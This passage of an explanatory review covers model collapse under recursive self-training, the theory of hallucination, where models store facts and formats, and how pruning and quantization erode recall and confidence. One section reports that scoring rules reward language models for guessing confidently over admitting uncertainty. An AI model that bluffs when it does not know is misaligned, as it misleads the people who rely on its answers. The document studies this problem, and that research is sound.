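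On the mixed corpus of Wikipedia, everyday scenes and arithmetic problems, the models lost about half of their factual margin but little of their grammar, as expected in the confidently wrong phase. On Wikipedia alone, grammar fell about as far as facts, and sooner. By the fourth stage, Llama had 50% of its grammar margin and 70% of its factual margin left, and Gemma had 61% and 78%. Shabgahi and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the more varied corpus may have given the models more practice with ordinary sentences.

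The arithmetic scores don't help settle the order, because the models solved at most 8.1% of the problems even at the start, and Llama's score on the mixed corpus rose to 9.3% before ending at 5.9%.

The factual test also has limits. It tests recognition, and the models were learning from their own rewritings, so a lower score can mean that a model has forgotten the true version of a passage or that it has learned a false one. Shabgahi and colleagues give the example of a passage about the basketball player Michael Jordan, who had openly admitted to gambling losses. In later stages, the rewritten passage quotes him as denying that he ever gambled and includes an invented $50,000 fine from the league. But the passage already contained broken phrases at the first stage, such as "That's how I made wrote a book", so a reader would have had some warning.

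Their tables also show that an overall score can hide the loss of older facts. Llama's score on facts from the whole Wikipedia corpus rose from 64.0% to 69.2% because each stage added new human text, but its score on the oldest portion fell by 16 points.

### The range of sentences

BLiMP tests how a model ranks sentences that someone else wrote, whereas Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It*, studied the text that models write themselves. Liu trained five models with up to 2.8 billion weights on their own output for ten rounds. In the smallest, GPT-2, question marks became 92% rarer and passives 56% rarer, while connectives such as "however" and "moreover" more than doubled. Each sentence in such text can be grammatical even though the text as a whole uses a much narrower range of constructions.

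The results also show that a damaged model can sound more tentative even as its predictions become more certain. Hedges such as "perhaps" and "possibly" became 44% more common in GPT-2's output, while its perplexity on its own text fell by 68%. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) likewise found that a model's predictive uncertainty shrank well before its standard validation scores changed.

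Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained two models with 7 billion weights over ten generations, restarting from the base model each time. Grammar software could still parse at least 94% of the text at the end, but sentences with similar meanings had become less likely to share a structure. The study's measure of this regularity rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31. Neither this study nor Liu's tested factual accuracy, so their results support only half of the proposed order, namely that sentences can keep a recognizable form through many generations, though they lose variety.

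### Larger models and more text

Most of these experiments involve fine-tuning a model on a small corpus. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, worked at a scale closer to real pretraining. They used the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of OLMo-2, an open model. In each of three rounds, the model wrote a billion tokens and then continued its pretraining on them. The table gives the scores when the model wrote without any prompt. Natural Questions consists of open-ended factual questions, while MMLU and HellaSwag are multiple choice.

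| | 7B, start | 7B, round 3 | 13B, start | 13B, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.0 | 26.0 | 34.5 | 33.0 |
| MMLU | 59.8 | 59.4 | 63.4 | 61.9 |
| HellaSwag | 81.3 | 80.9 | 84.8 | 83.3 |

The smaller model lost about 10% of its factual recall and about 1% of its margin over chance on MMLU, which is consistent with losing recall before recognition. The larger model lost about 4% on both. Prompting the 7B model with a few words of real text also narrowed the difference. These drops are too small to count as a "confidently wrong" phase, but they are a reason not to assume that larger models collapse as Gemma 3 1B did.

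Nakamura and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to compare the synthetic text with the original pretraining text and judge which was more valuable as training data. It preferred the 7B model's text in 10.8% of comparisons in the first round and 1.4% in the third. By this measure the writing had clearly declined, while the exam scores had hardly changed. This is nearly the opposite of the "confidently wrong" phase, in which a model loses facts but still writes fluently.

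*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) measured how much ability passes to a child model trained on its parent's text. After 2 billion tokens, the child of a small Qwen model had recovered 78% of its parent's margin on SciQ, a science quiz, but only 19% on HellaSwag and 12% on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. Answering simple science questions was therefore among the abilities that passed on best. The tests differ in difficulty, so the results don't cleanly rank facts against common sense, but they don't suggest that factual knowledge is always the most fragile.

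### Replacing human text or keeping it

The synthetic text does cause damage of its own. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) included the control that Keisha and colleagues lacked, models trained on real text for the same number of generations. By the fifth generation, a model with 160 million weights trained on synthetic text had 2.13 times the perplexity on human text of its counterpart trained on real text. For Gemma 2 2B, the ratio was 1.46.

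Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, proved that a simple model must eventually collapse if it learns only from its predecessor. In their version, each generation estimates the probabilities of the next token, after one fixed context, from n samples that the previous generation produced. They track the sum of the squared probabilities, which reaches 1 when a single token has all the probability. Its expected value after m generations is

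S_m = 1 − (1 − 1/n)^m × (1 − S₀)

With 100 samples and a starting value of 0.5, this gives 0.82 after 100 generations. The chance that a given token ends up with all the probability equals its original probability. If the right token starts at 0.7, 70% of such series end by always producing it and 30% end by always producing a wrong token, with complete confidence in both cases.

Seddik and colleagues showed that a model can avoid total collapse if its training data contains few enough synthetic samples relative to real ones. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) reports that the output of a small GPT model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text lost almost all variety without real data, but that a modest share of real data kept training stable.

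Keeping the old human text is even safer. In the "replace" design, each generation's output replaces the earlier data. In the "accumulate" design, developers add the output to all the earlier data, including the original human text. Le compared the two with a simple model that predicts each word from the two before it. After 12 generations on a book by Darwin, perplexity on human text was 7.7 times its starting value with replacement and 1.3 times with accumulation. The accumulated corpus also kept every rare word, but this was inevitable because it still contained the original text.

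Researchers disagree about how complete this protection is. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists accumulation among the methods that mitigate collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work arguing that it only delays collapse, and *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that it works only under certain mathematical conditions. Some of the disagreement is about definitions, since Guo and colleagues cite a count of eight for model collapse. A small loss that levels off may count as collapse under one definition and success under another.

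Which human text developers keep affects which facts a model retains. The models of Shabgahi and colleagues received new human text at every stage but still lost the oldest facts, because the models' own rewritings had replaced the passages that stated them. Le tested factual recall directly in a second experiment, with 2,000 fictional people who each lived in one of 50 cities. With 30% fresh text per generation, models that restarted from the pretrained weights named the right city for 19% of the people, compared with 55% for models trained only on fresh text. The losses were mainly among rarely mentioned people, and knowledge of the most frequently mentioned people barely declined. Models that continued from the previous generation's weights reached 65%, because they added each generation's facts to those they already had.

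Adding real data can also improve a model's predictions without making its output more varied. When He and colleagues made a quarter of the radiology training reports real, perplexity on real reports in the fourth generation was 8.19, not far above the starting value of about 5.4. Without real data it was 211.5. But the synthetic reports used only 43 different words, even fewer than the 62 in the run without real data. Perplexity on real reports alone would not have shown that the model's own reports were still nearly identical.

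### How closely the loop resembles practice

Seddik and colleagues call training only on the previous model's output a worst case that is unlikely in real applications. Developers have archives of human text, and they rarely train on everything a model writes. In *Language Generation with Replay*, Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) list the usual precautions as data cleaning, watermarking and policies on synthetic data, but add that some developers ignore the problem.

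The precautions depend on knowing where text came from. Myakala and colleagues point out that developers often have a corpus of mixed, undocumented origin, so they can't easily decide what to keep as human text. This problem is serious for text collected from the web today, but less serious for older archives, which developers can keep because of their date. Myakala and colleagues use such an archive as their reference for human writing.

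*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) mixed self-generated text into fine-tuning on a new task and found that it reduced the loss of old abilities, mostly in very small models. Those models were also learning from other data, whereas a model trained repeatedly on only its own text has nothing to correct its mistakes. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that reported improvements from self-training also depend on prompts and filters that people designed.

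Medical records may come closer to the pure loop than the web does, since one hospital's software can draft many similar documents that later become training data. He and colleagues cite a survey in which 31.5% of US hospitals already used generative AI in their record systems in 2024. But doctors edit those drafts and write their own notes, and new patients bring conditions that no earlier model has described. Restarting every generation also departs from practice if *SIGMA* is right that real pipelines pass on their weights. He and colleagues acknowledge that real contamination would probably build up more slowly than in their experiment.

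## Why facts might disappear before grammar and format

Experiments have produced conflicting results about which ability a damaged model loses first, but there are several theoretical reasons to expect it to lose facts first. Most of these reasons are based on frequency. Nearly every document follows the rules of grammar, while a particular fact may appear in one document out of thousands.

### Rare facts drop out of samples

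Suppose that one document in 10,000 mentions a certain fact. A model that has learned this proportion exactly writes 10,000 new documents, and its successor trains on nothing else. Each document leaves out the fact with probability 0.9999, so the chance that all of them do is

0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.37

In that case the successor is never trained on the fact and can't pass it on. Subject–verb agreement appears in almost all of the 10,000 documents, so the chance of losing it this way is practically zero.

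Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how long an item lasts if each generation simply copies the frequencies in its predecessor's output. Take an item that occurs λ times in the original text, and let its count vary according to the Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare events. The chance that the item is gone after k rounds is then

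exp(−λ g_k), where g₁ = 1 and g_(k+1) = 1 − exp(−g_k)

| Mentions in the original text | Gone after 1 round | Gone after 10 rounds | Gone after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 96% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 18% | 68% |
| 100 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 2% |

An item's lifetime is roughly proportional to its original count. Suresh and colleagues conclude that forgetting is slow when samples are large, and that common words and phrases might survive very many rounds.

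The best-known account of model collapse rests on the same idea. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) treat the series of models as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. An item that drops out of one generation's text has probability zero in the next model, so it never comes back. Once only one item is left, every later sample is identical. This is an absorbing state, one the chain can't leave, and the chain eventually reaches such a state with probability 1. Shumailov and colleagues use "early collapse" for the initial loss of rare items and "late collapse" for the later convergence on a distribution unlike the original.

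Seddik and colleagues estimate that if each model learns a context from n samples, the average time until one token has all the probability is between order n and order n². Their simulations suggest that it is close to n. They point out that a model with many contexts has few samples for each, so the loss happens faster. A question about an obscure person is an example of a context with few samples.

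Real declines can be much too fast for this mechanism alone to explain. In the chest X-ray experiment by He and colleagues, the number of different words in the reports fell from 8,186 to 94 in four generations. By the formula above, an item mentioned once has a 0.31 probability of surviving four generations. Even if all 8,186 words had occurred only once, about 2,550 should have remained.

Shumailov and colleagues name two other sources of error that could help explain the difference. A model may be unable to represent the true distribution, or training may fail to find the best fit. The way a model generates text also matters. In their language-model experiment, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on the same Wikipedia corpus that Keisha and colleagues later used. They generated each new training set with beam search, which keeps the most probable continuations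 and discards the others. Beam search therefore removes rare content systematically, whereas in the Markov-chain argument rare content disappears by chance. Keisha and colleagues sampled at random, but only from tokens that were both among the 64 most probable and within the top 95% of the probability, so a name in the remaining 5% could not appear.

The OPT experiment doesn't settle whether facts go first, because the team measured perplexity rather than factual accuracy. Perplexity on human text rose by 20 to 28 points from 34 when they kept none of the original data, and only slightly when they kept a tenth of it. In their published sample, the ninth-generation model continued a prompt about church towers with a list of jackrabbits with different-colored tails, which has recognizable grammar and nothing to do with architecture. But the first model had already misdated an eighteenth-century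 church to the late nineteenth century. The sample is evidence that sentence structure can outlast the topic, but it doesn't show that the model knew the facts and then lost them.

Shumailov and colleagues also caution that complete collapse may not occur within a few generations. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites later analyses arguing that the severity of collapse depends on strong assumptions and could be lower in realistic training. But the prediction about rarity has some direct support. In Le's experiment with fictional people, the models mostly lost the cities of people the text rarely mentioned.

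Whether sampling loss spares response format depends on what the training text contains. If models train on their predecessors' answers or medical reports, every document is an example of the format. Keisha and colleagues trained on pieces of Wikipedia, which contain plenty of grammar but hardly any multiple-choice questions. Sampling loss should therefore have threatened the habit of answering such questions at least as much as any obscure fact, and the habit should have been among the first things to disappear.

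### A toy model of drift

Sampling can also make a model certain of a wrong answer. A toy example, which doesn't describe any real system, uses a large set of questions with two possible answers each. The first model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on every question. It answers each question ten times, and the next model adopts the frequencies in those answers. If eight are right, the new probability for that question is 0.8.

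Training on its own samples doesn't push the model toward either answer, so the probability of the right answer stays at 0.6 on average. On individual questions, however, the probability drifts. The spread p(1 − p) is largest when the two answers are equally likely and zero when the model is certain. By the formula from Seddik and colleagues, it shrinks on average by a tenth in every round.

In the table, accuracy is the share of questions on which the most likely answer is right, with ties counting as half. Confidence is the average probability of the most likely answer.

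| Round | Accuracy | Confidence | Average spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.60 | 0.240 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.65 | 0.216 |
| 2 | 68% | 0.69 | 0.194 |
| 5 | 62% | 0.78 | 0.142 |
| 10 | 60% | 0.87 | 0.084 |
| 20 | 60% | 0.96 | 0.029 |
| 50 | 60% | 1.00 | 0.001 |

Most of the accuracy disappears in the first two rounds, while confidence takes dozens of rounds to reach its maximum. The model starts out underconfident, with an expected calibration error of 0.40. By the second round, its average confidence is close to its accuracy, and after that it becomes increasingly overconfident. In the end the calibration error is 0.40 again, but the model gives a wrong answer with probability 1 on 40% of the questions, and its confidence no longer distinguishes them from the rest.

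The fall in accuracy is visible only if the tester always takes the most likely answer. A tester who samples one answer per question would measure 60% in every round and conclude that the model had not changed.

Suppose that the model follows a format rule with probability 0.999. The chance that all ten samples follow the rule is 0.99, and if they do, the rule's probability becomes 1 and can't fall again. Over any number of rounds, the model loses only one such rule in a thousand. Facts therefore disappear before format, and in the "confidently wrong" phase the model gives many wrong answers with high confidence and an intact format.

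However, this difference comes entirely from the starting probabilities, so a format rule that starts at 0.6 is as vulnerable as a fact that starts there. Gemma 3 1B passed about 80% of the checkable instructions in IFEval before any recursive training, so it probably followed many format rules much less than 99.9% of the time.

The toy model can't explain what happened on the Cortés question. Gemma gave the right answer a probability of 0.999 at the start of the runs with 25% and 50% synthetic text. Drift alone would make such an answer wrong in at most one in a thousand cases. Yet Gemma switched to the same wrong answer in both runs, so something must have pushed it toward that answer. Perhaps Gemma had become worse at using the passage, or training on encyclopedia text had changed how it chose among options.

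The toy model's biggest omission is generalization between examples. Seddik and colleagues make the same simplification in their theory, where each context is a separate symbol and learning about one has no effect on the others. In a real language model, all contexts share the same weights. Millions of different sentences support a grammatical rule, so its effective sample is far larger than ten and it drifts much more slowly. A person's birthday gets no such support from other people's birthdays. This difference strengthens the case that grammar outlasts facts. But shared weights also mean that damage to a component many answers rely on could spoil all of them at once, which might be why output can abruptly turn into gibberish.

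The toy model also assumes that the next model trains on answers to the test questions themselves. In most experiments, the next model trains on other text, and the tested facts change only as a side effect of changes to the shared weights. Restarting each generation from the original weights would restore much of the lost knowledge. The result also depends on random sampling. If the first model always gave its most likely answer, the next would train on ten right answers out of ten, and both accuracy and confidence would go to 100% and stay there.

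### Facts without a pattern, and tests that reward guesses

Language models are prone to factual errors even without a recursive loop. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) considers a model trained once on error-free text. It compares writing a valid statement with the apparently easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. A model can reject the misspelling "Greatings" because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text, but no pattern helps it reject a wrong birthday.

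To connect the two tasks, they use the language model as a judge. It sees a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors, and it accepts a statement if it assigns it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They prove that

writing error ≥ 2 × judging error − |V| / |E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration at that one threshold. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V| / |E| is tiny. If the model can't tell true birthdays from false ones, it must often write false ones, unless it is badly calibrated. For example, a model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but its probabilities don't match the training text.

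For facts without a pattern, the result becomes more specific. The singleton rate is the share of training examples that are the only one to answer their question. With N examples, at least 99% of the time,

writing error ≥ singleton rate − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once among a billion examples, the two middle terms subtract about one percentage point, so a calibrated model gets at least 19% wrong. With only 10,000 examples, the term with N is 0.90, so the bound guarantees nothing. An earlier version of this theorem, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not cover prompts or "I don't know" answers. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) treats the sampling corrections in that version as negligible for realistic amounts of data, which leaves a trade-off between errors on rare facts and calibration.

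This theory also applies to facts that survive sampling loss. A fact expected to appear once in the next corpus has a 37% chance of being absent and a 37% chance of appearing exactly once. Many surviving facts are therefore singletons, and the next model will probably get a good share of them wrong. Its false statements then enter the following corpus, so the theory's assumption of error-free training text no longer holds. Kalai and colleagues expect even higher error rates in that case.

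In this theory, a model reliably avoids grammatical errors only if it is good enough to represent the grammar. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", it can't use "She" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If the prompts start with "She" and "He" equally often, it's wrong at least half the time. They don't discuss damaged models, but pruning could plausibly bring back errors of this kind.

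Kalai and colleagues also explain why a model guesses instead of admitting ignorance. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore scores 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t / (1 − t) points for each error. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so the same guess scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6 points on average.

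A model that has learned to guess would presumably keep guessing after damage removes some of its knowledge. That would explain why its answers about forgotten facts have the right form and an assured tone, but not why they have high probability. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. Each answer looked definite, but their disagreement suggests that no single date had most of the probability. By contrast, Gemma kept giving the same wrong answer to the Cortés question with high probability.

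High probabilities for wrong answers are still compatible with the theory. Pretraining keeps δ small because a model with a large δ could improve its training score by rescaling its probabilities. Later training with rewards has a different objective, and Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart in which GPT-4 is well calibrated before this step and less so after it. Gemma 3 1B IT has also had reward training, so it may have been overconfident before anyone damaged it.

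### Where models hold facts and formats

If facts and response format relied on different parts of a model, damage could remove one and spare the other. Interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, have looked for such parts by changing individual components and seeing how the answer changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes proposals from 2021 and 2022 that feed-forward layers, which process each token position separately, store facts. Locating the relevant layers is still a standard first step in editing a model's knowledge.

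*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) gives the clearest example of a part of a model that is specific to facts. It studied neurons in the early layers of Qwen2.5-7B that respond to a particular person or place. Suppressing these neurons made the model unable to recall facts about that one person or place. This is close to what a confidently wrong phase would require, but the effect was weaker and less consistent in the other models tested.

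*Darkness Visible* (2026) disputes the older evidence for "knowledge neurons". A component can strongly influence an answer without containing it. The study repeated the original method on 20 prompts in one layer of a small model. On average, 7.3 of the 20 highest-ranked neurons for each prompt belonged to a group of 27 that directed the flow of information, and these were largely the same whether the answer was Paris or Jupiter. Switching off the top 20 raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points, though one would expect it to fall if they stored the fact.

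Other experiments separate the content of a fact from the form of the answer. In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked three models with 3 to 4 billion weights which continent a country is in. From questions with one-word answers like "Africa", they calculated the internal change that corresponds to moving from Africa to Asia. When they applied the same change while the models were answering with adjectives, all three shifted from "African" towards "Asian". So the models partly represent the continent independently of the word for it.

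The independence has limits. When the prompt defined arbitrary codes, such as "dax" for Africa, the change worked for only one of the 11 sets of codes that the models could use correctly. The test was also small, with 12 questions for each model and answer type. It concerned temporary activity during an answer, whereas training and pruning alter the weights, and two things that are separate in the activity can still depend on the same weights.

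In another experiment, Wei and colleagues isolated a component of Qwen's activity that indicates which country the question is about. Reversing it made the model prefer the other country's continent on 15 of 96 questions. The reversal didn't change the weights, so the model still had the right fact but used the wrong one. Such an error is as well formed as a right answer, and to someone who saw only the output, it would look as if the model had forgotten the fact.

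*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) presents the strongest evidence against a clean division between facts and formats. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva searched for small sets of components that a model needs for one fact in one question format, such as an open question, a multiple-choice question or a true-or-false statement. When they tested facts about countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, switching off such a set reduced accuracy on the targeted fact and format by 29–89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%.

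The training history of a related model, OLMo-3-7B, suggests the same. Elhelo and colleagues found that when the model could already retrieve a fact in one format and was generally competent in a second, it still could not retrieve the fact in the second format in 47.9% of cases. Facts that the model could at first produce without answer options carried over to most other formats in 40–90% of cases, compared with 3–42% for facts that it could at first only recognize.

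Damage could therefore remove a fact for open questions but leave it available for multiple choice, so a test in one format would be misleading. Reasoning can also bypass some of the damage. In Gemma 2 9B, switching off the components for a fact in one format reduced accuracy by 20–72% when the model answered directly, and by 12–30% when it reasoned first. But Elhelo and colleagues trained their search to find sets of components with narrow effects, and they used only facts that the model recalled well in every format. Pruning or further training is unlikely to damage a model so selectively.

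Research on instructions is less advanced. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) reports that models form a compact internal summary of an instruction right after processing it. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compared models before and after instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches them to follow requests. It tested them on questions with a context that contradicted what they had learned. Eight or nine of the ten most important attention heads, which move information between token positions, were the same before and after tuning, so tuning seems to change how a model uses its existing parts more than it builds new ones.

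If that is also true of response formats, they may be easier to disturb than grammar, which the model learned throughout pretraining. Further training on plain text could weaken the control that instruction tuning added while leaving grammar and facts intact. This would fit the samples from Keisha and colleagues' run on purely synthetic text, where Gemma seemed to lose the answer format before grammar.

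*Rewired or Gated?* also offers a possible explanation for wrong answers to questions about a supplied passage. In the base models, suppressing just five heads lowered the rate of following the context by 0.31 to 0.83. A model with damage to those heads could answer a question about the Cortés passage incorrectly even if it had lost no facts.

### What the arguments predict

The arguments agree that facts are vulnerable, but they have different implications for the rest of the phase.

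| Argument | Facts at greatest risk | Format survives if | Probability of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling loss | Rarely mentioned ones | The new training text contains it | No prediction |
| Drift | Those the model was unsure of | The model followed it almost always | Rises towards 1 |
| Lack of a pattern, rewarded guessing | Those that appeared once | The habit of answering survives | Low if the model is calibrated |
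| Separate components | Those whose components are damaged | Its own components are spared | No prediction |

The prediction that models lose obscure facts first has the broadest theoretical support. To test it, researchers need to compare facts that the model answered equally well before the damage, because accuracy that starts near chance can't fall much further. The prediction may also apply only to training on model output. Pruning removes weights without regard to how often a fact appeared in the training data, and some compression experiments find that accuracy falls proportionally more on well-known facts.

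The prediction that format disappears last is weaker, because grammar should last in almost any loop that trains on ordinary prose, while an answer format should last only if the new text keeps including examples of it. Researchers could test this by running the same recursive loop twice, once on encyclopedia text and once on questions with answers. If the second model kept its format much longer while losing facts at a similar rate, the content of the training text would explain much of the confidently wrong phase.

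Only drift implies rising confidence. In the toy model, answers to a repeated question should become more alike with each generation, and a wrong answer should end up as probable as a right one. If models instead lose facts and then guess, as Kalai and colleagues describe, repeated answers should disagree, even if each one sounds certain. Asking a damaged model the same question twenty times, with sampling on, would help distinguish drift from guessing.

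## Pruning and quantization experiments: which ability fails first

Compression is a useful way to test which ability fails first. Researchers remove or round some of a finished model's weights and ask it the same questions before and after. Because they don't train the model on new text, it can't learn a false fact or a different way of answering in the process. They can also control how much they damage the model, for instance by removing 10%, 20% and 30% of the weights from separate copies.

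Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Models commonly use 16 bits per weight, and with 4 bits each weight can take only 16 different values within its group. Pruning removes weights. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights that seem unimportant to zero, while structured pruning removes whole components such as layers or attention heads. Patterns like 2:4 and 4:8 fall in between, zeroing two of every four or four of every eight neighboring weights. Many methods run a small sample of text through the model to judge which weights matter. Engineers call this sample calibration data, but the term is unrelated to calibrated confidence.

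### Recalling facts and reading them in the prompt

*The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023), an early experiment of this kind, compared what pruned models could remember with what they could work out from the prompt. The main tests used four models with 13 to 33 billion weights. Some questions came without supporting text, some with a passage that contained the answer, and some with a passage that gave a made-up answer, which the model was supposed to repeat. In another task, the prompt showed 32 labeled lists of four numbers, and the model had to label a new list. For each task, the table shows how much the team could prune before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value.

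| Task | Weights removed |
|---|---|
| Trivia questions, no passage | 30% |
| Web questions, no passage | 40% |
| Trivia questions with a passage | 50% |
| Search-engine questions with a passage | 60% |
| Questions with a passage that contradicts the facts | 70% |
| Labelling lists of numbers | 60–70% |

The questions with passages also help show whether pruning damaged the models' ability to answer in the right format. Every question-answering prompt contained one solved example, and an answer counted only if it exactly matched the expected one. If pruning had stopped the models from giving short answers, scores would have fallen on the questions with passages too. The models therefore began to lose facts while they could still answer in the right format, as in the confidently wrong phase. However, the team didn't measure confidence, and the 5% threshold marks only the start of each decline.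 The models also had an example to copy, which is easier than following an instruction.

Jin and colleagues suggest that the number of weights needed to store facts grows in proportion to the number of facts, while a small set of weights, usable for any task, may be enough to learn from a prompt. Unpruned models of different sizes showed a similar pattern. Accuracy on questions without passages fell by more than 5% from OPT-30B to OPT-13B, but with a passage, even a model with 6.7 billion weights stayed within 5% of OPT-30B. A pruned model may therefore simply resemble a smaller one, which recalls fewer facts but answers almost as well from a passage.

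LLM-KICK, a set of tests that Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues introduced in 2023, produced a more dramatic result. According to *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (Kodathala and Vunnam, 2026), every pruning method did clearly worse on knowledge-intensive tasks, sometimes with only 25–30% of the weights removed, although perplexity barely rose. With sparsity patterns such as 2:4, models lost over 97% of their accuracy on factual questions while perplexity still looked reasonable.

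Kodathala and Vunnam's experiments let us compare recall and recognition in the same pruned models. They removed 42–46% of the weights from two Qwen3 models, either in a fixed pattern or by letting another AI model decide how much to prune from each layer. FreebaseQA tests recall with open trivia questions, and MMLU tests recognition with multiple-choice questions. The table gives the share of each ability that remained after pruning, with MMLU scores corrected for guessing.

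| Model and pruning | FreebaseQA | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 4:8 pattern | 3% | 22% | 9.7 → 60.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, AI-guided | 50% | 60% | 9.7 → 19.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, 4:8 pattern | 2% | 9% | 13.6 → 81.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, AI-guided | 6% | 42% | 13.6 → 39.4 |

Recall fell further than recognition in all four cases, but the two tests cover different facts, and only FreebaseQA requires the model to write an answer. Perplexity also rose steeply here, unlike in the LLM-KICK summary. Some of the wrong answers may therefore have been garbled text, which a near-zero score on open questions doesn't distinguish from wrong names.

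### How confident models are in answers they have lost

Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, also measured confidence. They compressed instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B with 11 methods at several strengths, and collected the questions that each model answered correctly before compression and wrongly after it. The questions came from PopQA, a set of about 14,000 open questions, which the team sorted into three equal groups by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. The table shows three mild compression settings for Llama, which has a perplexity of 7.1 before compression.

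| Compression | Perplexity | Right answers lost | Median confidence on them (tail / middle / head) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit quantization (GPTQ) | 8.4 | 22% | 0.50 / 0.56 / 0.60 |
| 30% of weights removed (Wanda) | 9.3 | 23% | 0.51 / 0.53 / 0.59 |
| 5% of layers removed (ShortGPT) | 9.9 | 35% | 0.46 / 0.49 / 0.51 |

At the mildest setting, models lost between 7.5% and 56.5% of their right answers, depending on the model and method. The largest loss was in Llama with AQLM, another 4-bit method. Llama's perplexity was 8.4 with both AQLM and GPTQ, but it lost two and a half times as many answers with AQLM. Wu and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it shows that perplexity can be a poor guide to recall.

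These figures count the correct answers a model lost under compression but not the ones it gained. When an intact model gives two answers nearly equal probability, any small disturbance may switch its choice, sometimes from wrong to right. Llama originally answered 26% of PopQA correctly, so losing 22% of those answers affects about 6 questions in every 100. If the compressed model gained 5 others, its accuracy would fall by only about 1 percentage point. Wu and colleagues don't report the gains, but they describe accuracy under mild compression as stable, which suggests that gains offset many of the losses.

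For stronger compression, the reported numbers are enough to estimate the gains. With 2-bit AQLM, Llama lost 59.2% of its right answers, which alone would have left it with 10.6% of all questions right. Its accuracy was 12.3%, so for every 100 questions, it newly answered about 2 correctly and lost about 15, a real loss of recall. For the mild settings, a good control would be to rephrase the questions for the uncompressed model and count how many right answers it loses.

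The confidence figures also need checking, because they are calibrated values rather than raw answer probabilities. For each compressed model, Wu and colleagues used a fifth of the questions to fit an isotonic regression, a curve that converts raw confidence into the share of answers that were right. They then applied it to the remaining questions. A confidence of 0.55 therefore means that about 55% of answers with similar raw scores were right. Even a perfectly calibrated model has positive confidence in its errors, so a median of 0.4 to 0.6 is not in itself evidence of overconfidence.

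Confidence was a poor warning that an answer had been lost. After this adjustment, a model's average confidence should roughly equal its accuracy, which was at most about a quarter for Llama, but its confidence in the lost answers was around twice that. Some of this gap was expected, because the intact model could answer all of these questions, so they were probably easier than average. It would be more useful to compare the lost answers with the right answers that the compressed model kept. A threshold could catch many of the lost answers if the kept ones had a median confidence of 0.9, but not if their median was 0.6.

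At least one of the confidence figures seems to be wrong. With 2-bit OmniQuant, another quantization method, Llama's accuracy was below 2%, but Wu and colleagues report a median confidence of around 0.4 on the lost answers, which make up about 24% of all questions. If half of those answers had a confidence of 0.4 or more, they alone would raise the model's average confidence to almost 5%, but the adjustment should have kept it near 2%.

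Expected calibration error (ECE) on PopQA fell in 100 of the 105 combinations of model and setting, but the changes were small, from a fall of 2.5 points to a rise of 0.4. Some of the largest improvements came from collapsed models, whose accuracy and confidence were both close to zero, so they don't mean that the answers became more reliable. The team also refitted the curve for every model, so these ECE values don't show how overconfident a compressed model would look with the old curve or the raw probabilities.

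The results by popularity go against the prediction that tail facts disappear first. Head facts remained the most accurate group, but on PopQA the models lost a larger share of their right answers about head facts than about tail facts in 93 of 105 combinations. For example, removing 5% of Llama's layers eliminated 19% of its right answers about the most obscure subjects and 38–40% of the others. On a second set of questions, Head-to-Tail, the proportional loss was greater for head facts in only 48 of 105 combinations, so the pattern may depend on the questions. The few right answers about obscure subjects may include educated guesses, such as a person's likely religion given their country, which a model can keep making without knowing anything about the person.

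Wu and colleagues counted an answer as right if it contained an accepted answer anywhere in the text, so extra words didn't lower the score. Their study shows that models can lose recall and keep moderate confidence. But they didn't sort the wrong answers into plausible, vague and garbled ones, so the study doesn't show whether models still gave plausible answers after losing the facts.

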